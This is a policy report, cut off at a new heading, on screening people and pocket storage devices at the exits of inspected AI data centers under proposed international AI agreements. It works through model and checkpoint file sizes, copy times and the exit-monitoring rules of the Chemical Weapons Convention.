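# Small storage media and personnel screening at the perimeter of an inspected AI facility

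## What is being inspected, and why do small drives matter?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit what those computers may do. Inspectors from other countries or an international body would need to enter data centers and check whether the host (the state whose site they visit, together with the company that runs it) had complied. Much of what they would look for is data, which an employee can carry through the gate in a pocket on a memory card, USB stick, solid-state drive or phone.

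### What the building holds

Most of the equipment in an AI facility is hard to move. Racks of servers hold the AI chips, specialized processors that do the arithmetic, alongside network switches, storage servers, power equipment and cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a full draft treaty. It puts the price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. Hardware like that carries serial numbers, and inspectors can count it.

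A chip looks much the same after a forbidden job as it did before, so the clearer traces are in files. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are strong evidence that somebody trained the model. Anyone who has them, and enough chips, can run it, so they are also what a host would least like to lose.

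Training adjusts the weights little by little over days or months. Machines fail along the way, so engineers regularly save a copy of them, called a checkpoint, which often includes the extra data needed to resume the run where it stopped. The run also produces a training log, which records its settings, its progress, and what hardware it used and when. A log is far smaller than a checkpoint but may be more incriminating.

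What counts as a prohibited run depends on the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned outright.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site.
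- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement has a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP.

These are strict numbers. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have caught it.

Other proposals use different rules. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also consider a rule against training without a license, and rules about which data or algorithms a developer may use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that a model must pass certain safety tests before wide release. They point out that under most such rules a verifier has to establish which models, data and code the host actually used and then test them. A log would not be enough to check a rule of that kind, so inspectors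 would want the weights.

For a plain FLOP limit, though, a log can be almost enough to determine compliance. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. An accurate log would normally include both numbers, so an inspector could do the calculation.

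Inspectors may also arrive too late to catch a training run in progress. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their figures imply that 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in a little over a day, ignoring the losses from linking so many chips together. Frontier training usually takes far longer, but a run just over the threshold could finish before anybody suspected it. Inspectors would then have to look for the files it left behind. The host could erase those files to hide the run, but if it also wanted to keep the model, it would need a copy somewhere else.

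### How a short-notice inspection would go

A short-notice visit to a suspected site, requested by another party to the agreement, is usually called a challenge inspection. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends it as a precedent for AI because it covers any facility in any member state, and that state has no right to refuse. Challenge inspections are the main model for inspecting a suspicious data center, but the paper notes that no state has ever used one.

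The 2025 draft treaty gives the most concrete picture of how the AI version might work. A state with credible information asks an Executive Council for an inspection. The council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must agree by consensus. Read literally, this lets either country block an inspection on its own soil, a large departure from the chemical weapons model. Once the council calls an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to grant access. Both the requesting state and the suspected state must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year unless the council changes the limit.

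During those 24 hours, the inspectors, or officials acting for them, wait outside while the staff are inside. The draft allows surveillance of the site during the wait and checks on anyone who leaves, which in practice requires agreeing on a perimeter around the site and monitoring its exits. The host may have had more than 24 hours to prepare. If the accusing state starts with the draft's dispute procedure, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The right to check people at the gate begins only when the council calls the inspection.

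The draft provides for continuous verification at sites a state has declared, possibly with resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Because those sites may already be monitored, challenge inspections matter most for undeclared sites.

Wasil and colleagues list what inspectors could check inside a facility, namely chip identifiers, the activity logs that future chips might keep, records of large training runs, and signs of hardware tampering. They name hiding hardware and doctoring logs as two obvious ways to cheat. Doctoring a log works better if the true log, and any checkpoint that contradicts the false one, is no longer in the building.

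### Where things stand in December 2026

No agreement known to be in force gives anyone the right to inspect an AI data center for compliance with an international rule on AI. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the international proposals as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Diplomacy has advanced since then, but not as far as inspections. In September, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States and China would hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. In November, the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither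 side had explained how this would work.

The closest existing practice is American export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules on selling advanced chips abroad, can send people to check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say that inspectors on such a visit should read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the records. They suggest that methods like these could later serve international agreements.

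They also cite a 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during a visit. If people will go to that much trouble to fake a room full of servers, they would probably also be willing to hide a drive in a pocket.

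An export check of this sort establishes where the chips are. Establishing what they have computed is much harder. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centers as something governments could deploy now. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published from Oxford in July 2025, conclude that rules on data center computation are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Both can be right, since inspectors could count chips now but would struggle to prove what ran on them last month. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, the latest joint work by American, Chinese and other researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

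### What the proposals say about the exits

The 2025 draft treaty comes closest to addressing the subject. During the 24-hour wait, "any people or vehicles leaving the site may be inspected" by officials from a party to the agreement. On paper this is a broad power, and it goes beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars inspectors from searching people on their way out. But the clause does not specify whether inspecting a person means checking a badge, using a metal detector or searching pockets, and it does not mention storage devices. The draft's article on training does mention them, but its rule applies to inspectors, who may not take electronic storage devices or data away from the training facility. That rule addresses a fair worry about theft of the host's secrets, but it does not cover an engineer who leaves with a checkpoint.

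Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on the history of arms control in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post that grew out of a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. Their data cover 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They propose relying mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with site visits as a backstop. Anomalies in computing activity would automatically trigger challenge inspections, because states have tended not to accuse violators with powerful patrons. The post does not discuss staff carrying storage out of a site.

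The RAND paper and the Oxford report put most of their hopes in the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the network between the chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

None of the six is a check at the gate. Harack and colleagues discuss human inspectors, but they highlight a scheme that would put special verification hardware in data centers and analyze sensitive data in a separate facility that both sides trust.

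If either plan worked as intended, the pocket drive would matter less, because a trustworthy record of the computation would exist no matter what staff took out. Neither plan is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until the research is much further along. They say the methods that depend on people are the most readily available for now.

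Scher's 2026 paper approaches the problem through banned research. It proposes international warrants to search properties, files and computers, on the reasoning that researchers leave written records. Those records are useful to inspectors only while they stay where inspectors can find them. The paper also lists "controlled work environments to prevent evasion" among its measures for declared AI organizations, and rules on personal devices would fit under that heading.

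### Cable, vehicle, person

Data can leave a site along a network cable, in a vehicle or on a person. A large transfer over a cable takes time and produces traffic, and inspectors could ask the host to record the outside connection or cut it during the visit. A vehicle can carry whole servers, but arms inspectors have decades of experience with vehicles. This report covers data carried on a person, and personnel screening, which means checking people and what they carry, by machine or by hand.

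Experience with inspecting vehicles does not transfer well to small drives. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a class of nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched the trucks that left it, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent and note that the inspectors could weigh a departing vehicle, and in some cases x-ray it, if it was large enough to carry one of the missiles in question. They could safely ignore anything smaller. Model weights allow no such cutoff, because a drive could be smaller than any size the two sides agreed to ignore.

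## What fits in a pocket, and when would a violator carry it out?

A memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold a complete copy of one of the largest AI models ever published. It is less clear whether anyone would need to carry that card past an inspector. A host that only wants to hide a forbidden run can destroy the files on site, and a host that wants to keep the model may have copied it elsewhere weeks before anyone complained.

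### How large is a model?

The size of a model's files follows from one line of arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters (here, the same thing as weights) takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Developers mostly train at 16 bits or more and often round the finished weights to 8 or 4. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it usually still works well.

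Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a good test of the formula because anyone can download it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 TB. The formula predicts 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter, so the actual files are 11% larger, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. This is probably because 4-bit formats also store shared scaling factors, and developers tend to keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. An estimate within about a tenth is accurate enough here.

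Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It also has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the weights at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, and adds that only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. The model therefore takes less compute to run but is no easier to carry, because it uses different parameters for different words and anyone who wants to use it needs all of them.

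The companies behind the strongest closed models generally do not publish parameter counts. At 4 bits per parameter, a model would need more than 4 trillion parameters to be too large for a 2 TB card.

### What a checkpoint adds

A checkpoint that can resume training is several times larger than the model because it also stores data from the optimizer, the routine that sets how far to shift each weight at every training step. The most common optimizers, the Adam family, keep two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the corrections computed from the training data) and one of their squares. The checkpoint has to include both averages for training to resume where it stopped.

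*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the breakdown for training software from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The software saves each weight and its two averages at 4 bytes (32 bits) each, or 12 bytes per parameter. In a real run with 166.7 billion parameters, the checkpoint was 1,863 GiB, or 2.0 TB in the units drive makers use. It would be too large for a 2 TB card by less than a gigabyte.

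*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter. It includes a further 2 bytes for the 16-bit copy of the weights that the chips compute with, which the Allen Institute's software leaves out because it can rebuild that copy after loading. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that a checkpoint takes at least seven times the space of the 16-bit model, which gives the same total. *BitSnap* (2025) puts a checkpoint for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 2.3 TB, or about 13 bytes per parameter. A conventional checkpoint for a trillion parameters therefore takes 12 to 14 TB.

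This number may fall. *BitSparse* (2026) describes a setup with a newer optimizer, Muon, that keeps one running average per parameter instead of two. With everything at 16 bits, the weights and the average together need 4 bytes per parameter. That figure is for memory during training, but a file holding the same data would be about the same size, or 4 TB for a trillion parameters. *BitSnap* reports compressing the weights by a factor of 16 and the optimizer's data by a factor of 2, which would bring 14 bytes per parameter down to about 6.

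A host in a hurry might not want the whole checkpoint, since running the model takes only the weights. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimizer's data essential for continuing the training, while *LLMTailor* says leaving it out causes large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. Training without that data therefore seems harder but still possible. A host would prefer to take 12 to 14 bytes per parameter but may need only 2 or fewer.

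The 70-billion-parameter model whose training would just reach the outright ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter takes up 840 GB. A 1 TB card could therefore hold everything needed to use the banned model and continue training it.

### Logs, code and add-ons

The most incriminating files are tiny by comparison. In the 2 TB checkpoint that Tao and colleagues describe, everything except the three big arrays of numbers fits into about 43 MB. Those 43 MB include the run's configuration, token count and list of training data. About 0.002% of the checkpoint may therefore be enough to show that the run broke a FLOP limit.

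A full training log is larger but still fits on a small memory card. If a run takes 100,000 steps and records 100 eight-byte measurements at each, the log is 80 MB. Detailed records from thousands of machines could run to many gigabytes, which would still fit on the cheapest cards. A million lines of training code, at 40 characters a line, take 40 MB.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for some purpose, can also produce a small file. A popular method freezes the original weights and trains a compact add-on, called an adapter, for each of the model's large tables of weights. For example, a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. Its adapter could be two tables of 8,192 by 16, which together contain 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. If the same ratio held across a model with 70 billion parameters, its adapters would take up about half a gigabyte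 at 16 bits per number.

The draft treaty sets a lower ceiling for further training, so a forbidden run could well be of this kind. If the original model is already public, the violator would need to carry out only the half-gigabyte adapter.

### What a person can buy

A microSD card measures 15 by 11 millimeters and is about a millimeter thick, and the largest on general sale hold 2 TB. In April, Lexar (2026) announced a 2 TB card that writes at up to 180 MB per second. SanDisk sells a 2 TB card for about $570, according to Tom's Hardware's *8TB SD cards are set to ship shortly after a two-year delay*.

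Larger cards have been delayed but are coming. In August 2024, SanDisk announced a 4 TB microSD card and an 8 TB card in the larger SD format. Samples were almost ready to ship by mid-2026, according to Digital Camera World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!*. The cards will work only in devices that support a newer standard. In TechRadar's *'SDUC cards in multi-terabyte capacities are already shipping'*, the SD Association, the industry body behind the format, says that some sectors already receive multi-terabyte cards. The standard allows for cards of up to 128 TB, enough to hold a full checkpoint for a model with 9 trillion parameters.

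Pocket solid-state drives are a little thicker, and one of them, the Crucial X10, holds up to 8 TB. StorageReview's *Crucial X10 Review* says it measures about 65 by 50 by 10 millimeters, weighs 42 grams and writes at up to 2,000 MB per second, and listed the 8 TB version at $440. Two 8 TB drives would hold the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. USB sticks are in between in size, with 2 TB models on the market since 2017, and top-end phones now come with 1 or 2 TB. All of these devices cost very little compared with half a million dollars for 16 chips.

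Advertised speeds are best cases, and many drives slow down during a long copy once their fast buffer is full. Memory cards come with a guaranteed minimum write speed, which is 30 MB per second for Lexar's V30-rated card. A long copy onto that card would run at 30 to 180 MB per second, and 100 is a fair guess. For a pocket drive, 1 GB per second is half the advertised peak. Cards are catching up with drives, and GamesRadar+'s *SanDisk finally launched a 1 TB microSD Express Card* covers one that uses a much faster connection.

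### Copying against the clock

Copying time is file size divided by speed. Half a terabyte is 500,000 MB, so at 100 MB per second it takes 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. Two terabytes take 5.6 hours at that speed and 33 minutes at 1 GB per second. The table gives times for the other files, calculated the same way. Its slowest case uses the Lexar card's guaranteed minimum speed.

| What the host copies | Size | At 30 MB/s | At 100 MB/s | At 1 GB/s |
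|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and counters of a run | 43 MB | 1.4 seconds | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| Adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.5 GB | 18 seconds | 5 seconds | under 1 second |
| 70 billion parameters at 16 bits | 0.14 TB | 78 minutes | 23 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Full checkpoint of that model | 0.84 TB | 7.8 hours | 2.3 hours | 14 minutes |
| A trillion parameters at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 4.6 hours | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
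| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 14 hours | 4.3 hours | 26 minutes |
| A trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 19 hours | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| Full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model | 12 TB | 4.6 days | 33 hours | 3.3 hours |

The host would have 24 hours' notice under the draft treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. At 100 MB per second, everything in the table except the 12 TB checkpoint could be copied within either period. At 1 GB per second, the checkpoint could be too. Shorter notice would be worth having for other reasons, but any notice period that diplomats are likely to agree on would leave enough time to copy a model.

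When someone starts watching the gate matters more. Officials first have to get to the site, whatever the draft allows from the moment of the call. In each hour before they arrive, a violator can write another 0.36 TB to a memory card or 3.6 TB to a pocket drive. If the draft's five-day dispute procedure comes first, a single stream at 100 MB per second can copy 43 TB before anyone has a right to stand at the exit.

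All of this assumes that the host waits for a warning before it starts copying, and it has no particular reason to.

### Hiding the run or keeping the model

If a host has finished a forbidden run and learns that inspectors are coming, deleting the files is a better way to hide the run than carrying them out through the gate. Deletion requires no accomplice and leaves nothing for a search at the gate to find. It may leave traces on the drive, which is a reason to remove the drive instead. But a missing drive is also some evidence of a violation, at least where inspectors have an inventory to compare with the racks.

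A host that wants to keep the model has several options, and only one of them leads past the person at the exit:

| Choice | Does it hide the run? | Does the host keep the model? | Could a check on people leaving stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite the files | Partly, since other records may survive | No | No |
| Send a copy over the network, then delete | Partly, and the transfer may leave its own record | Yes | No |
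| Move everything out before the watch begins | Yes, if nothing stays behind | Yes | No |
| Rely on a copy already kept elsewhere, then delete | Partly | Yes | No |
| Carry a copy out during the watch, then delete | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The obvious alternative to carrying data out in a pocket is sending it over the network. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, modest for a data center, moves 2 TB in about 27 minutes. It needs no courier, and outsiders may not notice the transfer among the facility's other outgoing traffic. But the operator's own equipment may record it. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call monitoring and logging essential at the machines that move data in and out. They also mention, as does a draft standard known as SL5, that some high-security AI data centers can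 cap the speed of their outgoing gateways. A cap of 10 MB per second, for example, would stretch a 2 TB transfer to more than two days. Such caps are meant to stop thieves, but they would also leave a dishonest host with fewer ways to get data out, provided that the host could not lift them.

An existing copy elsewhere is harder to deal with, because ordinary engineering produces one without any intention to cheat. Large training runs crash often. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of training at Meta with 419 unexpected failures, nearly eight a day. Developers therefore save checkpoints frequently and in several places. Han and colleagues' own system keeps recent changes in the memory of the machine and of a neighboring machine, and sends full copies to remote storage, which survives even if a whole rack of servers fails. The remote storage may be in another room or in a cloud service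 in another country. If last night's checkpoint were already abroad, the host could delete everything on site and lose only a few hours of progress, so an engineer who carried out this morning's version would be taking a risk to save very little.

The same goes for a model already in use. Companies that serve a model to customers, or to their own researchers, often run it in more than one data center, in which case the perimeter around one of them does not contain it.

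How much a host would risk to keep the model depends on how long it would take to train again. A run just over the 10^24 limit takes about a day on 10,000 H100 chips, so a host that expects to have those chips to itself again next month loses little by deleting the weights, as long as it keeps the code, the settings and access to the training data. The code and settings come to well under a gigabyte, and most of them are probably already on engineers' laptops or in their memories. If the run took months on a whole campus, the weights are worth carrying out, but they are also large enough that copying them takes some planning.

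The host may also be more than one actor. The state might not have known about the run, in which case the company has to get its files past its own government as well as the inspectors. Or one engineer might act alone, to protect a career or to sell the weights. People in that position cannot order a transfer to another site or switch off the logging, so carrying out a drive in a pocket may be their best option. NIST's draft lists data exfiltration and model theft among the major threats to AI data centers.

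Some people might also carry a drive out to give it to the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs to be effective and useful for checking many kinds of claims. If the host's guards run the checks at the gate, whistleblowers are the people most likely to be deterred.

### What deletion leaves behind

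Deleting a file usually removes the entry the computer uses to find it and marks the space as free. The contents can stay on the drive until new data replaces them, although many solid-state drives soon clear the space on their own. Overwriting replaces the contents at once. Neither deleting nor overwriting removes copies stored elsewhere or records showing that the file existed.

A European antitrust case shows how deleting evidence during an inspection can go wrong. In March 2023, officials of the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, inspected fragrance companies, including the American group International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF). According to the Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*, a senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with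 a competitor. Nobody at IFF told the officials, who noticed the deletion while going through employees' phones that they had asked to see, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *€15.9 million for deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection* (2024) also notes. IFF then admitted the deletion and helped recover the messages.

The fine, announced in June 2024, came to 0.15% of IFF's turnover. EU law allows up to 1% for obstructing an inspection. The Commission considered 0.3% appropriate and halved it because the company had cooperated.

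It helped that the inspectors had the legal power to examine business records on any medium, forensic specialists on the team, a company with good reasons to cooperate once caught, and the phone itself. If the employee had left the building with the phone before anyone asked for it, the inspectors could still have demanded it from the company, but they would have had nothing to examine that day. This is the best argument for caring about exits even when the violator only wants to hide something, because a specialist can search a device for traces of deleted data only if the device is still there.

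This case supports only limited conclusions, because it came to light through the inspectors' success, and successful deletions are not publicized. An AI inspectorate could also hardly expect the same cooperation from a government that had approved the forbidden run, and a fine of €15.9 million would hardly deter it.

A data center would probably hold more traces than a phone. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The storage zone holds checkpoints, the management zone handles job scheduling, monitoring and much of the logging, and the access zone handles outside traffic. Someone who erased the checkpoints would still have to deal with records showing that a job had occupied thousands of chips for weeks. The draft also says that operators need records tracing data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. An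 employee acting alone would find it very hard to remove all these traces in a day. A company's management would find it easier, and a state with months to prepare could keep a second, harmless set of records from the start.

Because of that last possibility, Scher and Thiergart look for evidence that does not depend on one set of files. They propose that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do, which verifiers could test, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The host would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Erasing a checkpoint would not explain those hours. Interviews have a similar advantage, since the engineers who worked on a run will remember it after the files are gone. However, the registry does not exist yet, and many of the report's other proposals need years of research.

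### When a check at the gate adds something

Personnel screening catches a violator only if the good copy is still inside when the watch begins, the host can't or won't use the network, somebody tries to carry the copy out, and the screening finds it. The chances of these steps multiply. If, for illustration, 20% of violators still have their only good copy inside, half of those try to carry it out, and screening finds 80% of the drives, then screening would catch 8% of violators. A perfect scanner would raise that to 10%. Starting the watch a few days earlier, when 60% still had their only good copy inside, would raise it to 24% with the original scanner.

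At least at first, the money is better spent on getting a screening team to the gate quickly. If the host has not started copying a large model onto memory cards before the call, a team that arrives within two or three hours has a real chance of getting there before the copying is finished. If the team arrives only after a five-day exchange of diplomatic notes, people will have had days to carry out whatever they liked.

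Screening adds most at sites that already have strict security. A facility that is cut off from outside networks, keeps its backups in the building and never lets weights leave has closed most of the other routes, usually to guard against spies. The only copy may well be inside, and a person's pocket may be the only way out. Scher and Thiergart call it promising to use strong security to keep weights inside a data center and then monitor that data center closely, but this plan has an obvious weakness if staff can walk out unchecked. A secret government site could also fit the description. At an ordinary commercial data center, with fast connections and backups in several regions, checking pockets would do little to protect the weights.

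The timing problem goes away at declared sites that inspectors monitor all year, because monitoring is already under way. However, staff would have to go through the checks every working day rather than only during a rare emergency.

If the watch does start in time and the network is closed or monitored, the host must either leave the model where inspectors may find it or destroy the only copy. Destroying it might leave inspectors without proof of a violation. But the prohibited model would be gone, which is a better result for an agreement against building such models than if someone had carried the weights out.

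## What have arms inspectors been allowed to do to people leaving a site?

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors detailed rights over the trucks that leave a suspected site but no rights over the people who leave. The closest precedent for evidence small enough to carry is Iraq between 1991 and 2003, where inspectors searched for documents under powers that the UN Security Council had imposed after the Gulf War.

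### Two days without an inspector at the gate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets the rules for challenge inspections. The accusing state can withhold the site's location until the OPCW must pass it on to the inspected state, at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

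The accused state has no right to refuse an inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one that it finds frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies. The accusing state may first ask for written clarification, which an American company would have five working days to provide. The state may skip this step, and would be wise to if it fears that evidence will disappear.

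The clock starts when the team reaches the point of entry, which for the United States is Washington Dulles airport. A secret training run would most likely be at a site that the host had never declared, and for undeclared sites the latest permitted times are as follows:

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened | Who is watching the exits |
|---|---|---|
| –12 | The host knows which site the inspectors want to see | Nobody has to |
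| 0 | The team lands and presents its mandate | Nobody has to |
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave | The host |
| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter | The inspectors |
| 108 | The team gets access to the site | The inspectors |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | The inspectors |

The gate can therefore go unwatched for a full day after the host learns the location, and the host itself may do the monitoring for another day. In those 48 hours, one memory card writer running at 100 MB per second could copy about 17 TB, which is more than a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. A host with something to hide would use the full 48 hours, but that is the maximum, and a host eager to clear its name could bring the inspectors to the gate sooner.

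The accuser proposes a perimeter at least 10 meters outside the buildings, and the host may propose a different one that encloses all of it. The two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours, but this doesn't delay exit monitoring, which starts as soon as the inspectors reach the host's line. If they never agree, the host's line stands. An article-by-article analysis on the government's US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site notes that the treaty uses only "should" in describing where the host's line runs, so the host can ultimately draw it anywhere that encloses the requested area. At a data center on a large shared campus, a line drawn far out would add exits to watch and mix a few dozen relevant engineers with thousands of other people.

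### What inspectors may check

Paragraph 23 of Part X requires the host to collect information on every land, air and water vehicle that leaves. The host can keep traffic logs, take photographs, film the exits or use chemical detectors that the inspectors supply. It can also let some of the inspectors go ahead to the site and do this themselves. According to the American analysis, the purpose is to record, and possibly discourage, attempts to move evidence out before the team arrives, above all at private plants that the government doesn't control. The same reasoning would apply to AI, where a government might not know what a company had been training. But the duty covers only vehicles, so the host need not record an engineer who walks out with a memory card.

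Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over monitoring the exits. Paragraph 26 gives them the right to identify the vehicle exits, keep traffic logs, and photograph and film the exits and the traffic. They may also go, under escort, to any other part of the perimeter to check that nobody is leaving another way. They must stay within a 50-meter band around the outside of the perimeter, and under paragraph 31 they may not unreasonably hamper or delay the facility's normal work.

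Paragraph 29 also gives inspectors a right to inspect departing vehicles under managed access. The host negotiates how closely they may look and can protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. If it refuses a full look inside a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation. The American analysis records that US negotiators insisted on the words "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" so that inspectors would have no right to inspect every vehicle.

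Under paragraph 30, people leaving the site and the personal passenger vehicles they leave in are "not subject to inspection". Anyone or anything entering the site is also exempt. According to the American analysis, personal passenger vehicles include cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles that belong to individuals, but not government, military or commercial vehicles. Inspectors could therefore ask to look inside a data center's delivery van but not inside an engineer's own pickup. They could probably look under the seats of a company shuttle bus, though not in the passengers' bags.

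This exemption would let people carry out very large amounts of data. A hundred of the 8 TB pocket drives described earlier would hold 800 TB, weigh 4.2 kilograms and fit in a small backpack. The trunk of a car could hold the servers themselves. Inspectors also can't check people on their way in, so an employee could bring in all the blank drives needed.

Inspectors might still learn something about people by filming the exits, which paragraph 26 allows. The paragraph doesn't require them to stop filming when someone leaves on foot. Paragraph 30 is better read as ruling out searches but not filming, though a host could object that filming a person is a form of inspection. The footage wouldn't show what people had in their pockets, but it would show who left and when, which would help inspectors decide whom to ask for an interview.

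No state has ever used a challenge inspection, so there is no record of how a host behaves during the 48 hours or whether anything important has ever left a site under the exemption for people.

### Why the treaty exempts people

The negotiating governments chose this exemption, though at least one delegation wanted the opposite. They negotiated the convention at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. In 1984 the United States proposed to the conference that inspections be allowed at any time and place, with no right of refusal. By 1991 it was working on a more detailed scheme. That July it put forward a new text on challenge inspections, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard 1991).

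The negotiating text before the Conference on Disarmament in January 1992 contains two alternative sentences, both in square brackets to show that diplomats hadn't agreed on them. One exempted people and passenger vehicles leaving the site. The other would have stopped all traffic in or out, by land, water or air, unless the inspectors could check its contents. The final treaty kept the first and added the word "personal" before "passenger vehicles", which seems to leave company cars and buses open to inspection.

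The same draft shows that delegations disagreed about the aim of these measures. Some wanted inspectors to have a right of "securing the site", while others preferred "exit monitoring". The finished treaty uses both phrases but defines "securing the site" as exit monitoring, so the second group prevailed in substance. The treaty also left out a proposal to let inspectors secure the outside of any building within the perimeter.

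The negotiating record gives only a general reason. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), the committee's chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, described the treaty as a balance between credible verification and the protection of national security. This explains why there are limits on inspectors, but not why the limit is drawn at people and their cars.

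The American analysis is more specific, explaining that paragraph 30 addresses concerns about the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches. It repeatedly cites the amendment in its account of the exit rules. It says the host's duty to record traffic is acceptable because the host needn't stop or search anybody, and that the term "vehicular traffic" was also chosen to address Fourth Amendment concerns. Constitutional law was clearly an important consideration for the United States, which had also written much of the early text. But the analysis is one government's explanation of a treaty that many governments negotiated, and others may have cared more about military secrets or how their citizens would feel.

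There was probably a practical reason too, although none of these documents gives it. A militarily useful stock of chemical weapons weighs tons, and so does the equipment that makes it. Production also leaves traces that a worker can't carry away in a jacket, and paragraph 36 lets inspectors look for them by taking wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water at the perimeter. Without searching pockets, chemical inspectors would therefore miss little beyond the odd notebook or sample vial. AI inspectors could miss the prohibited product itself, because it would fit in a pocket and copying it leaves no traces in air, soil or water.

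### Could a host agree to more?

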